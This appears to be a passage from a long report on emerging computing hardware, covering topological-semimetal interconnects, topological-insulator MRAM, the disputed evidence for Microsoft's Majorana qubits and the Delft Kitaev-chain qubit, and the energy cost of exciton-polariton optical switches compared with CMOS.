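Extra charge carriers from impurities could also have lowered the resistivity. Cheon and colleagues calculated that this would require a shift of about 200 millielectronvolts in the energy of the electrons that carry the current. They then measured how the resistance of one wire and one bulk crystal oscillated in a magnetic field at 2 kelvins, and inferred that this energy differed between the two by only about 5 to 11 millielectronvolts, which is good evidence against that explanation. The evidence for surface conduction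 is less direct, because the oscillations came from electrons in the interior. The team's model matches the low resistivity only if surface electrons travel about 100 times as long between collisions as interior electrons do, and nobody measured that time directly.

Earlier niobium arsenide ribbons, grown from vapour and about 200 nm thick, had a resistivity of about 3 µΩ·cm, lower than that of the much thinner moulded wires. Cheon and colleagues suggest that the ribbons were smoother or had more of the crystal face that hosts the protected states. If so, a wire's shape and crystal orientation could matter as much as its width.

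Three wires failed at 26, 42 and 79 million amperes per square centimetre, all below the figure for copper. Another wire's resistivity doubled after a day in air and then levelled off, so the wires would need a protective coating. Techno-Science's *Ce matériau devient un meilleur conducteur lorsqu'il est miniaturisé* reports that the wires conduct better than copper at around 10 nm, but the smallest wires in the preprint are 40 nm across.

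Chip.pl's *Amerykanie mają alternatywę dla miedzi w mikrochipach. Ma właściwości, które trudno pojąć* (2026) says niobium arsenide is unlikely to reach commercial chips because arsenic compounds are toxic. But chip factories already add small amounts of arsenic to silicon. The moulding step looks like the harder problem because it runs at 700 °C, far above the limit for a partly built chip.

Cobalt silicide contains only elements that chipmakers already use. Guy Cohen and colleagues presented cobalt silicide wires less than 10 nm across at the 2026 VLSI Symposium on chip technology. Lanzillo, Garate and Chen (2026) summarise the result in *Grain-Boundary Scattering between Chiral Domains in Chiral Topological Semimetal CoSi*. As the cross-section fell from 400 to 100 square nanometres, the resistivity fell from about 0.5 to 0.15 times that of bulk cobalt silicide. By *R* = *ρL*/*A*, a wire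 of the same length with a quarter of the area would have only about 20% more resistance. However, bulk cobalt silicide is a much easier standard to beat than copper.

Lanzillo and colleagues also calculated what happens where two cobalt silicide crystals meet. The atoms in this material form left-handed or right-handed arrangements. When both crystals have the same handedness, some surface electrons cross the boundary almost undisturbed. When the crystals are mirror images, these electrons move to the opposite surface, and some turn back. Some of the same researchers had earlier calculated that a mirror-image boundary reduces surface conductance by about 55%.

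A manufacturer would therefore want crystals of one handedness throughout the wire. The calculations suggest that boundaries between crystals of the same handedness take less energy to form, so they may be more common. But the calculations describe perfect surfaces at absolute zero, and vibrations at room temperature would raise the resistivity and narrow the gap between the two kinds of boundary. The benefit also requires a minimum thickness, because in films two unit cells thick (about 0.9 nm), the top and bottom surfaces interact and most of the surface conduction disappears.

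### How much of the effect is topological

A material can also resist the size effect for a more ordinary reason, the shape of its Fermi surface, which is a map of the momenta of the electrons that carry current. If the Fermi surface is elongated, electrons move faster in some directions than in others, and fewer of them hit the sides of a wire cut along the right axis.

Mariani, Balduini and colleagues (2025), in *Orientation Dependent Resistivity Scaling in Mesoscopic NbP Crystals*, tested this in crystals of niobium phosphide a few micrometres across. They narrowed two samples step by step with an ion beam, one along an axis that conducts well and the other along an axis that conducts about ten times worse. At low temperature, where electrons travel several micrometres between collisions, the resistivity of the first sample rose more. Both samples fitted the formula

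*ρ* ≈ *ρ*₀ (1 + 3*ℓ*₁/8*w* + 3*ℓ*₂/8*h*)

where *ρ*₀ is the bulk resistivity, *w* and *h* are the width and thickness, and *ℓ*₁ and *ℓ*₂ are the distances between collisions in those two directions. The distance was about twice as long along the good axis. At room temperature, the width made no significant difference.

Every term in this formula increases the resistivity, so choosing a good crystal direction can slow the rise but cannot bring a wire's resistivity below the bulk value for that direction. Direction also cannot explain the results of Khan and colleagues, whose films are mostly amorphous and have no common crystal direction. It might explain part of the result for niobium arsenide, because most of those wires grew along the same axis. The absence of an effect in these crystals at room temperature is not evidence against surface conduction in the films, which were about a thousand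 times thinner.

Khan and colleagues do not fully establish the cause. The surface states may survive disorder, or a thin layer of mobile electrons may form where niobium phosphide meets the niobium seed. If that layer is the cause, removing the seed could also remove the effect.

### Ruthenium, molybdenum and cobalt

A topological wire also has to beat the ordinary metals that chipmakers could use instead of copper. Cobalt has a mean free path of 19 nm, about half that of copper, so its resistivity rises less in thin wires. Maeng and Lee cite an Intel process from 2017 that already used cobalt in local wiring. They also screened 551 cobalt compounds by computer for better conductors. *A Transport Framework for Evaluating Nanoscale Interconnect Materials* (2026) compares metals by modeling how they carry current and heat in narrow wires. It identifies ruthenium and molybdenum as promising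 because they conduct well at small sizes and need no barrier.

A metal that needs no barrier has a large advantage. In the example above, copper fills only 48% of a trench 10 nm wide, so a metal that fills the whole trench could have twice copper's resistivity and still match the copper wire's resistance.

This advantage also affects the comparison between niobium arsenide and ruthenium. Cheon and colleagues estimated that, at cross-sections of 1,250 to 1,400 square nanometres, their niobium arsenide wires would have about the same resistance as ruthenium lines and a higher resistance than copper lines. They assumed that the ruthenium lines had a barrier and a liner, without which the ruthenium lines would have a lower resistance.

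Another candidate, the layered crystal PdCoO₂, conducts almost as well as copper in bulk. *Mechanically Exfoliated Metallic Delafossite PdCoO2 Nanomembranes* (2026) reports a resistivity of about 3.4 µΩ·cm at room temperature in flakes peeled from a crystal, with no clear change down to a thickness of 40 nm. Chipmakers cannot wire chips with peeled flakes, but this resistivity is about a third of that of niobium arsenide wires of that size.

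| Material and sample | Size | How researchers made it | Resistivity at room temperature (µΩ·cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niobium phosphide film | 1.5 nm thick | Sputtered at 400 °C | 34, or 51 with the seed |
| Niobium phosphide ribbon | 5–6 nm wide, 1.5 nm thick | Cut from a sputtered film | 18 |
| Niobium arsenide wire | 40 nm across | Moulded at 700 °C | 9.7 |
| PdCoO₂ flake | 40 nm thick | Peeled from a crystal | 3.4 |

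The samples differ too much in size and shape for a fair ranking. Cheon and colleagues point out that films generally have lower resistivity than wires, even when the crystals are equally good.

Ruthenium is also much further along in development than niobium phosphide. Lanzillo and colleagues cite several papers from 2022 to 2025 on two manufacturing problems, etching ruthenium into wires and controlling its crystal grains. Equivalent work on niobium phosphide has barely started.

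### Writing magnetic memory

Magnetic memory, or MRAM, stores each bit as the direction of a small magnet and keeps it without power. In one design, a current through a layer under the magnet changes the magnet's direction by sending in electrons with aligned spins, which exert a torque. A topological insulator, which conducts on its surface but ideally not in its interior, should work well as this layer because the spins of its surface electrons depend on the direction of the current.

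The usual measure is the spin-torque ratio, which compares the flow of spin into the magnet with the flow of charge along the layer. It can exceed one, because an electron can pass on spin many times as it travels. Mellnik and colleagues (2014), in *Spin-transfer torque generated by a topological insulator*, measured ratios of 2.0 to 3.5 at room temperature for bismuth selenide under a nickel-iron magnet. Two years earlier, Pai and colleagues measured about 0.3 for a resistive form of tungsten that occurs in thin films.

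Per unit of current in the layer, bismuth selenide is therefore 7 to 12 times as effective as tungsten at turning the magnet. But its resistivity was about 1,750 µΩ·cm, roughly ten times that of the tungsten. Because the magnet on top is a metal, current flows through it more easily than through the bismuth selenide, and current in the magnet does little to turn it.

If the writing layer is 5 nm thick and the magnet is 2 nm thick with a resistivity of 100 µΩ·cm, only an eighth of the current would flow through bismuth selenide, compared with about 60% through tungsten. For the same total current, bismuth selenide's advantage in torque would shrink to between 1.4 and 2.5 times. For the same torque, the bismuth selenide device would use from about a third as much power as the tungsten device to slightly more.

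A topological material that conducts better would lose less current. Khang, Ueda and Hai (2018) reported a ratio of 52 for an alloy of bismuth and antimony with a resistivity of about 400 µΩ·cm. By the same calculation, the alloy would produce more than 100 times as much torque as tungsten. But published ratios for topological insulators vary enormously between films and measuring methods, so a single high value is weak evidence. The alloy also starts to melt below 400 °C. Disordered films of tungsten telluride, a topological semimetal, may be easier to make. Khan and colleagues note that these films conduct and convert charge to spin about as well as the crystalline material.

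Tungsten has a lower ratio but is already a standard material in chip factories. By 2018, Garello and colleagues at imec had made magnetic memory cells with tungsten writing layers on 300 mm wafers.

### From a test wire to a chip

Cheon and colleagues measured resistivity with four contacts, a standard method that excludes contact resistance. In a chip, current must also cross the junctions between wires and the vertical connections, called vias, that join them. In very short wires, where the new materials would be most useful, these junctions can contribute much of the total resistance. The resistivity of a single wire is therefore not enough to determine whether a complete connection would improve on copper.

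It is also uncertain how long the wires would last. Over years of use, current slowly pushes atoms along a wire until a gap opens, a process called electromigration. In the breakdown tests, researchers raised the current until the wires failed, and Cheon and colleagues think heat caused theirs to fail. The Stanford team has not yet tested electromigration separately.

Making wires in volume would also require different methods. The Stanford group drew its ribbons with an electron beam, which is too slow for mass production. Sputtering covers flat surfaces well but fills narrow trenches poorly, so a factory would probably have to etch the wires from a film, as some ruthenium processes do. Khan and colleagues deposited their films at 400 °C, but that does not show how the films would behave after repeated heating as the factory adds later layers.

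Finally, the samples are too few to show how often a wire would fail. Khan and colleagues measured five films of each thickness, and Cheon and colleagues based their average on three wires. According to IT-Online, one chip can contain up to 100 kilometres of wiring, about 33 billion times the length of one of those wires.

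## Disputed measurements on Majorana qubits

Researchers can measure the resistivity of thin niobium phosphide even though they are unsure why it conducts so well. Majorana zero modes are a harder case for forecasters because physicists disagree about whether anyone has observed them in a continuous wire. Microsoft still aims to build a quantum computer based on them by 2029.

### How a separated pair could protect a bit

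A Majorana zero mode is, roughly, half of an electron state. Electrons in a superconductor form pairs, and an unpaired electron normally needs a minimum energy, called the gap, to exist there. In a theoretical paper posted in 2000 and published in 2001, Alexei Kitaev described a wire that an extra electron could enter without any added energy, because its state would be split between two Majorana zero modes, one at each end of the wire.

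Such a wire can hold an even or an odd number of electrons at the same energy. This evenness or oddness, called parity, stores the bit. Noise at one end affects only half of the state, so it cannot change the parity.

The protection depends on distance. The two halves overlap slightly inside the wire, which gives the even and odd states different energies and gradually corrupts quantum information. Microsoft Quantum (2026), in *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device*, gives the unwanted energy as approximately

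*E* ≈ Δ e^(−*L*/*ξ*)

where Δ is the gap in the topological state, *L* is the length of the wire and *ξ* is the distance over which each half spreads. With a gap of 70 microelectronvolts (µeV), *E* is about 0.5 µeV if *L* is five times *ξ*, and about 0.003 µeV if *L* is ten times *ξ*. Doubling the length therefore cuts the unwanted energy about 150-fold. Length does not help if a stray unpaired electron enters the wire and flips its parity, an error called quasiparticle poisoning.

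A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, must also be able to hold a mixture of its two states, called a superposition. One isolated wire cannot be in a superposition of even and odd, so designers use two wires with four Majorana modes in total. Both wires are even in one state of the qubit and odd in the other. Operating the qubit requires both a Z measurement, which reads the parity of one wire, and an X measurement, which reads the joint parity of two modes in different wires.

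### The conductance peak and the retraction

Researchers first looked for an electrical sign of a zero-energy state. A Majorana mode should produce a peak in conductance at zero voltage when a metal contact feeds current into the end of the wire. In 2012 Leo Kouwenhoven's group at Delft University of Technology reported such a peak in an indium antimonide nanowire.

Ordinary states can produce the same peak. Defects and uneven voltages in a wire can trap electrons in small regions, and the resulting states, called Andreev bound states, sometimes have almost zero energy. Both halves of such a state can lie near the same end of the wire, where one disturbance affects both. Legg (2026), in *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport*, calls detecting a topological superconductor "notoriously difficult" for this reason and cites papers on the problem dating back to 2012.

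The height of the peak seemed to offer a stricter test. Theory predicts that a Majorana mode's conductance peak reaches 2*e*²/*h* at low temperature, equivalent to a resistance of about 12,900 ohms, where *e* is the charge of an electron and *h* is Planck's constant. In 2018 a Microsoft-funded team at Delft reported a peak of this height in *Nature*.

The journal retracted the paper in 2021. PostQuantum's *Microsoft's Majorana 2 Chip Achieves 20-Second Parity Lifetime* (2026) recounts how the physicists Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik showed that the team had presented its data selectively. A university review found that the authors had "unnecessarily corrected" data and been "caught up in the enthusiasm of the moment". *Nature* retracted a second Majorana paper from the same group in 2022.

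### Majorana 1 and the test for a gap

Microsoft (2025) announced Majorana 1 on 19 February 2025 as the first quantum processor with a "topological core", designed to scale to a million qubits on one chip. A *Nature* paper published that day reported a narrower result, a measurement of parity in wires made from indium arsenide and aluminium.

The team formed a loop by connecting both ends of a wire to a quantum dot, a tiny region that holds a controlled number of electrons. The dot's capacitance depended on the wire's parity and the magnetic field through the loop. As expected for a parity measurement, the capacitance jumped between two values over time, and the size of the jumps rose and fell regularly as the field changed. However, PostQuantum reports that *Nature*'s review of the paper included a caution that the results "do not represent evidence for the presence of Majorana zero modes".

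To find suitable voltages and magnetic fields, Microsoft had used a test it calls the topological gap protocol. *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)* (2025), Microsoft's defence of the test, describes it as a statistical analysis of current through a device with three contacts. The test looks for conductance peaks at zero voltage and for a gap that closes and reopens, which should happen when a wire becomes topological.

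Henry Legg of the University of St Andrews first criticised the test in February 2025. Legg's *Comment on "InAs-Al hybrid devices passing the topological gap protocol"* (2025) argues that the test's definitions varied even between measurements of the same device. In June 2026, *Nature* published his criticism of the Majorana 1 measurements, along with Microsoft's reply.

In one device, Legg found that the test indicated a gap at one setting of the contacts but not at another, and that the 2025 paper showed only the first result. He also found that the code mistakenly matched positive and negative voltages by their position in a list, although the voltages in one device ran from −66.18 to +63.64 microvolts. With the error corrected, more regions passed the test, and Microsoft had not tried to measure parity in them. In the underlying data he saw many low-energy states and signs of accidental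 quantum dots, but no clear gap.

Microsoft replied that the correction changed the estimated gap by less than 5 µeV at more than 96% of the points. The typical gap in its aluminium devices was about 30 µeV. It also argued that it had used the test only to choose settings, and that the capacitance signal was itself evidence of a gap, because contributions from many low-energy states would cancel out. The signal disappeared when the team cut the loop or lowered the magnetic field, and a second device gave similar results. Microsoft added that Legg had offered no other model that reproduced the signal.

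Microsoft's checks are good evidence that the signal was not random noise. They are weaker evidence that the wire was topological, because a wire can have a gap and still contain an ordinary state near zero energy. Legg also objects that the 2025 paper used the gap to justify its interpretation of the capacitance, while the reply uses the capacitance to establish the gap.

Other physicists are divided. In *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up* (Howlett, 2026), Frolov said that the 2025 paper "has no scientific value" and probably needs to be retracted. Chetan Nayak, who leads Microsoft's quantum hardware work, said the company stood by its results. According to PostQuantum, the theorist Sankar Das Sarma found the parity data persuasive but accepted that "people of goodwill could disagree".

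### Majorana 2

Microsoft announced Majorana 2 on 2 June 2026 and brought forward its target for a scalable quantum computer from 2033 to 2029. In *Introducing Majorana 2*, the company reports a mean qubit lifetime of 20 seconds, 1,000 times longer than before, and credits AI agents with helping to develop the chip.

The main change was to replace aluminium with lead. Breaking an electron pair takes more energy in lead, which has a superconducting gap of about 1,300 µeV, compared with 300 µeV for aluminium. With lead and a new semiconductor layer, the topological gap Microsoft reported from its test rose from about 30 to 70 µeV.

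Microsoft Quantum measured the parity lifetime in one wire, 3.5 micrometres long, on a chip designed for four qubits. The team first added and removed an electron 500 times a second to confirm that the signal followed the parity. It then stopped doing this and timed how long the parity lasted undisturbed. The 324 intervals, roughly two hours of data, gave a characteristic time of 22 ± 1 seconds. In the aluminium devices, the parity had lasted 1 to 12 milliseconds. If an operation takes one microsecond, the chance that the parity flips during it would be about one in 22 million, provided that the operation does not disturb the wire.

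This is a large materials improvement, but it does not show that the wire contains Majorana modes. Microsoft Quantum attributes the longer lifetime to lead, in which fewer electron pairs break and stray electrons pair up again faster. Those changes should also protect the parity of an ordinary state. An experiment on a simpler device, announced by QuTech (2026), the quantum technology institute in Delft, supports this interpretation. Researchers read the parity of a chain of two quantum dots, which has little topological protection. ICMM-CSIC, a Spanish institute that contributed the theory, reports that the parity lasted more than a millisecond, within the range of Microsoft's aluminium wires.

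A second experiment tested more directly where the states are. Microsoft's team monitored one end of the wire while adding an electron at the other. If a single ordinary state extended along the whole wire, the added electron would usually shift the signal at the far end. Across a range of settings, the shift corresponded to an energy of about 1 µeV or less, the smallest the team could resolve. Kartiek Agarwal of Argonne National Laboratory called the technique "fantastic progress" and thought it supported the case for Majorana modes. But Microsoft Quantum also expects little shift in a wire with several ordinary states, or with no energy gap, except at finely tuned settings. The result is therefore evidence against a single extended state, but it doesn't rule out these other explanations.

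The paper contains no X measurement, so it does not demonstrate a working qubit. Frolov and Legg also disputed the X measurements on Majorana 1 that Microsoft had published in July 2025. PostQuantum adds that the long lifetime was measured in a single wire and that Microsoft has not shown it in other devices or on separately made chips. Legg told *Science News* that nothing in the paper "resolves the fundamental issues". Nayak has said that the team has unpublished data showing that it can control its qubits and run quantum algorithms.

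The US defence research agency DARPA may provide a more independent assessment. It has moved Microsoft into the final phase of a programme that examines whether quantum computers could be useful by 2033. TechRadar's *DARPA is about to get close to Microsoft's biggest quantum gamble yet* reports that DARPA, which previously had only remote access, can now test Majorana 2 hardware at a new centre in Maryland. Microsoft's admission to the final phase means that DARPA's experts found its plan plausible, but does not confirm the presence of Majorana modes.

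### The Delft qubit

In November 2026 QuTech announced a qubit that avoids part of this dispute by building the states from separate, adjustable pieces. Zatelli, Roovers and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent parity oscillations in coupled minimal Kitaev chains*, used an indium antimonide nanowire with aluminium strips. Gate voltages divided the nanowire into two chains of two quantum dots each, with another dot connecting the chains.

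In a chain of two quantum dots joined by a superconductor, an electron can hop from one dot to the other, or a pair of electrons from the superconductor can split, with one going to each dot. When the two processes are equally strong, theory predicts a Majorana mode on each dot. Physicists call these "poor man's Majoranas" because they exist only at a finely tuned setting and are too close together to have much protection. Shifting the energy of one dot leaves the states with even and odd numbers of electrons at the same energy, but shifting both dots separates them.

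The team read the parities of both chains, connected the chains for a chosen time, and read the parities again. As the connection time increased, the probability of finding the original state rose and fell about 107 million times a second. The oscillation decayed in 26 nanoseconds, or just under three cycles.

Zatelli and colleagues then ran a check that was not possible in earlier conductance experiments. For well-separated Majorana modes, the oscillation frequency should be the same whether the two chains together hold an even or an odd number of electrons. They measured 113.4 and 117.7 MHz, a difference of about 4%. When they changed the settings of both chains together, the oscillations survived in only one of the two cases, as the theory predicts. When they detuned one dot in each chain, which left an ordinary qubit with two active dots, they detected no oscillations.

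| | Majorana 2 | Delft qubit |
|---|---|---|
| Where the modes should form | At the ends of a continuous wire | On four quantum dots |
| Superconductor | Lead | Aluminium |
| Time measured | 22 seconds | 26 nanoseconds |
| What the time describes | How long one wire keeps its parity | How long a controlled oscillation lasts |
| Published control of a superposition | No | Yes |

The two times measure different properties. A wire that keeps its parity for 22 seconds would store an ordinary bit well, but a superposition in the same device could decay much sooner. The Delft experiment does show control of a superposition, but its qubit is far too short-lived to be useful.

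Quantum-dot chains are also easier to compare with theory. The physicist Jay Sau told Physics World that researchers can put a simulation next to the experiment and see that they "look very similar". Zatelli and colleagues have published their raw data and code. Their results show that Majorana-like states can form in a carefully tuned chain, but not that they have formed in Microsoft's continuous wires, which have unknown defects. Microsoft helped to fund the Delft work.

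### What would settle the dispute

Bart Roovers, one of the Delft researchers, told Infobae in *Científicos lograron controlar una pieza clave para el futuro de la computación* (2026) that the best practical test is whether coherence, the time a superposition survives, improves as the chain gets longer. He is already working with qubits made from two three-dot chains. QuTech's *Majoranas on the move* (2025) reported a single three-dot chain.

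The qubit has to be idle during this test. Theory predicts that noise affects an idle qubit exponentially less as the chain gets longer. But an operation that works by connecting Majorana modes, like the one in the Delft experiment, has no topological protection at any length. If idle coherence did not improve in longer chains, researchers would first have to rule out disruption by stray electrons, which a longer chain does not prevent.

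The equivalent evidence for Microsoft's design would be X and Z measurements made in the same wires and repeated in many devices, with lifetimes that change with wire length as the theory predicts. Outside researchers would also need data from settings where the experiment failed. CNRS's *Sharing data to make science more reliable* summarises a 2026 paper in *Science* by Frolov and colleagues, who found that striking patterns in such experiments often come from fine-tuning in complex samples.

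The most distinctive test is braiding, which means exchanging Majorana modes. The final state should depend on the order of the exchanges, which does not happen with ordinary electrons. None of the experiments described here attempted braiding.

### What a working machine would compute

A topological quantum computer would run the same algorithms as other quantum computers, but its better-protected qubits would need less error correction. According to PostQuantum, Microsoft's 2029 machine is intended for simulating materials and discovering drugs. A larger machine could break the RSA encryption that protects much internet traffic. A 2021 estimate was that this would take 20 million imperfect qubits running for eight hours, and a 2025 estimate reduced the number of qubits to under one million.

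AI training is not among these uses. It consists mostly of multiplying large arrays of numbers, and no established quantum method would do this faster for current models. Unlike superconducting circuits for conventional logic, a topological quantum computer would therefore not substitute for an AI accelerator, even if Microsoft met its target.

### When to start counting

As with silicon, the lag for Majorana qubits depends on the starting point. The table assumes that Microsoft delivers its machine in 2029.

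| Possible start | Years to 2029 | Problem with using it |
|---|---|---|
| Kitaev's paper, 2000 | 29 | It was a theoretical proposal |
| Conductance peak, 2012 | 17 | Ordinary states can produce the same peak |
| Reported 2*e*²/*h* conductance, 2018 | 11 | *Nature* retracted the paper |
| Majorana 1, 2025 | 4 | Physicists dispute the evidence |
| Delft qubit, 2026 | 3 | It uses a different design with little protection |

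A forecaster listing discoveries in 2019 could reasonably have dated this one to 2018, but by 2021 that date would have been wrong. Kitaev's paper gives a firm date, but only for the idea. The time since an idea is not comparable with the lag for a material whose main effect researchers had already measured.

It is better to estimate separately the chance that the effect is real and the chance that a real effect leads to a product. Estimates of 50% and 20%, for example, give an overall chance of 10%. Past lags can help only with the second estimate, because they come from technologies that reached the market, all of which relied on real effects.

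## Laboratory tests of polariton switches

Polaritons are hard to forecast for a different reason than Majorana modes are. Physicists agree that polaritons exist and have already built switches from them, but it is unclear whether such a switch can compete with a transistor.

### How light can switch light

Photons do not interact in empty space. Inside a material, one beam of light can affect another, but the effect is weak and usually needs very intense light (Opala and Matuszewski, 2023, *Harnessing exciton-polaritons for digital computing, neuromorphic computing, and optimization*). Light is therefore useful for carrying data but hard to use for logic, in which one signal has to control another.

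An exciton is an electron bound to the hole it leaves behind when a semiconductor absorbs light. Unlike photons, excitons affect each other noticeably. If the semiconductor sits in an optical cavity, a structure that traps light of one colour, energy can pass back and forth between the excitons and the trapped light. When this happens faster than the energy leaks away, the two are strongly coupled. The cavity then has two mixed states, the upper and lower polaritons, with energies of approximately

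*E* = (*E*ₓ + *E*꜀)/2 ± √(*g*² + *δ*²/4)

where *E*ₓ is the energy of the exciton, *E*꜀ is that of the trapped light, *δ* is the difference between them and *g* is the strength of the coupling.

The energies of the polariton states shift as the cavity fills with polaritons. If a laser is tuned slightly above the lower state, little of its light enters the cavity at first. A weak second beam can switch this stronger one by adding just enough light to shift the state to match the laser. The cavity then suddenly admits far more of the laser's light.

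### From a chance discovery to a room-temperature gate

Claude Weisbuch found polaritons in a semiconductor cavity by accident. *Polariton BECs Theory and Concepts* (Laussy, 2026) recounts that he was trying to get more light out of a laser structure during a sabbatical in Tokyo, and kept seeing two peaks where he expected one. He and his colleagues published the result in 1992. In 2006 another group reported condensation, in which many polaritons gather in one quantum state. A condensate can amplify a weak signal because polaritons tend to join a state that others already occupy.

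*Polariton Condensate Transistor Switch* (2012) describes a condensate that flowed along a narrow ridge until a second, weaker beam blocked it. The device emitted light at a lower frequency than the beams that drove it, so one switch could not directly control another.

In *All-optical polariton transistor* (2012, published 2013), Ballarini, De Giorgi and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same frequency throughout. They cooled a gallium arsenide cavity to 10 kelvins and shone a 3.7-milliwatt laser on it. A control signal of about 30 microwatts was enough to switch on the main state, which then held up to 19 times as many polaritons as the control. These polaritons flowed 40 micrometres sideways and switched on a second device. The team made AND and OR gates with three devices.

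The team estimated that the polaritons under the laser spot held a few femtojoules at most. But the 3.7-milliwatt main laser stayed on throughout, and it delivers about 37 femtojoules during the device's switching time, which Opala and Matuszewski give as about ten picoseconds.

Another group operated a polariton switch at room temperature in 2019, using an organic polymer between two mirrors. Communications of the ACM reported picosecond switching, amplification, and AND and OR operations. A computer also needs to invert signals, turning 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, which AND and OR gates cannot do. Baranikov, Zasedatelev and colleagues added this ability in *All-optical cascadable universal logic gate with sub-picosecond operation* (2020) with a NOR gate, whose output is on only when both inputs are off. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NOR gates alone. In the 2020 gate, turning on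 either input diverted polaritons into a different state, which cut the output about 60-fold in roughly half a picosecond.

The output's photon energy was 2.595 electronvolts and the input's was 2.606, so the team needed a second pumped stage to convert one into the other. The pump also used a lot of energy. In one measurement, it delivered 200 microjoules per square centimetre to a spot about 40 by 26 micrometres, or roughly 1.6 nanojoules per pulse, which is about 400,000 times the energy of the switch that made news in 2026.

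### The 4-femtojoule switch

That switch comes from Bo Zhen's group at the University of Pennsylvania. The group reported it in *Physical Review Letters* in April 2026, in *Strongly Nonlinear Nanocavity Exciton Polaritons in Gate-Tunable Monolayer Semiconductors* (Wang, Kim and colleagues), and described it in detail in a 2024 preprint with the same title (Wang, He and colleagues). They placed a single layer of molybdenum diselenide on a silicon nitride beam 145 nanometres thick, patterned to trap light in about a twentieth of a cubic micrometre. It takes fewer excitons to change how the cavity behaves in a space that small.

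At 4 kelvins, the device's light transmission peaked at two energies 35 millielectronvolts (meV) apart, which corresponds to *g* = 16.8 meV and *δ* = 10 meV in the formula above. When a voltage added charge to the layer, the two peaks merged into one. This is good evidence that the peaks came from polaritons, because extra charge weakens the coupling.

Wang and colleagues then sent in 50-femtosecond laser pulses, 3,000 times a second. As the pulses became stronger, the excitons increasingly disturbed one another, the coupling weakened and the lower polariton moved up in energy. The team counted the device as switched when the polariton's peak had moved by half its width, or about 0.9 meV. If the peak keeps its shape, a shift of that size only halves the light transmitted at the original energy, whereas Ballarini and colleagues achieved an on/off ratio of more than ten.

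The figure of 4 femtojoules, about 15,000 photons, is an estimate. The pulses covered a range of energies about 30 times wider than the polariton peak, so most of their light never entered the cavity. The team calculated that a pulse matched to the peak would need at most a tenth of the energy of the pulses it had used. A matched pulse would also have to last about a picosecond.

After a weak pulse, the peak returned to its original energy in about one picosecond, but transmission took hundreds of picoseconds to recover, probably because impurities trapped some excitons. A switch that had to wait 200 picoseconds between operations could run at 5 gigahertz, a speed ordinary processors already reach. Cleaner crystals might shorten the wait.

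The preprint reports results from one device, and its record is for polaritons in 2D materials. An earlier voltage-controlled polariton switch used an estimated 0.5 femtojoules, according to SPIE's *A sub-femtojoule electrical spin switch based on liquid light*, though it also needed cooling. *Femtosecond switching of strong light-matter interactions in microcavities with two-dimensional semiconductors* (2024) cites a lithium niobate device that switches light with light without using polaritons. It works with femtojoules in femtoseconds but is millimetres long. The Pennsylvania device is an advance mainly because it is small and sits on a chip, with channels that carry light in and out.

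### Comparing 4 femtojoules with electronics

John Hennessy's 2026 lecture slides, *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, reproduce a widely used table of energies compiled by Mark Horowitz. The figures are old, and current chips use less energy per operation. The table below compares some of these figures with those for the polariton switch and with Nikonov and Young's calculations for CMOS.

| Operation | Energy (femtojoules) | Basis |
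|---|---|---|
| CMOS NAND gate | 0.05 | Nikonov and Young's calculation |
| CMOS 32-bit addition | 2.5 | Nikonov and Young's calculation |
| One polariton switch | 4 | Estimate from an experiment at 4 kelvins |
| 8-bit addition | 30 | Horowitz |
| 16-bit multiplication | 1,100 | Horowitz |
| Reading the nearest on-chip memory | 10,000 | Horowitz |
| Reading external memory | 1,300,000–2,600,000 | Horowitz |

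The 4 femtojoules is for a single switch, while Horowitz's 30 femtojoules is for a whole 8-bit addition, which takes many switches. A circuit that adds one pair of bits needs nine NAND gates, so an 8-bit adder needs 72. If half of them switched in a typical addition, at 4 femtojoules each, the addition would use 144 femtojoules, nearly five times Horowitz's figure. By Nikonov and Young's numbers, an entire 32-bit addition uses less energy than a single polariton switch.

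The optical figure also leaves out most of the energy a working system would use. If a tenth of the laser's electrical energy reached the cavity as light, the laser would need 40 femtojoules to deliver 4. Passing the result to an electronic circuit would take a detector and usually an amplifier. Cooling would use still more energy. Even an ideal refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvins to room temperature, so removing 4 femtojoules would take about 300. Reading data once from external memory uses at least 325,000 times as much energy as the switch, and a better switch would not reduce the energy of that read.

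High speed does not make up for high energy use. Stanford's *Optical logic?*, a web page on the work of the physicist David Miller, says that transistors can already switch in picoseconds. Processors run more slowly than that largely because the chip would otherwise melt. A polariton switch that used 4 femtojoules a trillion times a second would give off 4 milliwatts of heat. Nikonov and Young's limit of 10 watts per square centimetre would allow only 2,500 such switches on each square centimetre.

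Wang and colleagues expect better materials to cut the switching energy by up to 100 times and better cavities to cut it by at least another ten. Together, these improvements would bring it to about 4 attojoules, excluding the energy used by the laser and cooling. Nikonov and Young's transistor uses 20 attojoules. So far, however, the gap between polariton switches and silicon has widened. In *Are optical transistors the logical next step?*, Miller (2010) put the total energy of a silicon logic operation at about a femtojoule, so the polariton transistor of 2013 did not need much more. Polariton switches still need femtojoules, while Nikonov and Young's NAND gate, based on projections for 2018, uses a twentieth of a femtojoule.

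### Miller's criteria for an optical transistor

Besides his argument about energy, Miller listed six properties that a device needs before anyone can build large circuits from it, and wrote that nearly all proposals for optical logic lack most of them.

The output of one device must be in the right form to drive the next, and strong enough to drive at least two. Ballarini and colleagues showed directly that one device can drive another, and their amplification should be enough to drive two. The organic NOR gate can meet both requirements only with its extra pumped stage. Wang and colleagues did not connect their switch to another or report any amplification. In their speed test, the controlling beam came from above the chip, while the signal travelled along it.

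Each stage must also restore the signal, so that small errors do not build up along a chain. A sharp threshold helps, but none of these experiments linked more than two or three stages. Reflected light must not act as a new input either, and Miller warns that nonlinear optical effects do not normally prevent this.

Polariton devices do worst on Miller's requirement that a device should not need very precise settings. In the 2013 experiment, reducing one laser's power by 10% turned an OR gate into an AND gate. In a large circuit, an accidental drift of the same size would change the logic. The nanocavity has a similar weakness, because its resonance drifted by a few meV between measurements, more than the 1.8 meV width of the polariton peak. A large circuit would need thousands of such cavities, and their resonances would have to stay matched more closely than that.

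The last criterion is that signal loss should not change a 1 into a 0. A wire's resistance delays a voltage without altering its final value, but every loss in an optical path dims the signal. All three polariton devices represent bits by brightness, so they are vulnerable to this error.

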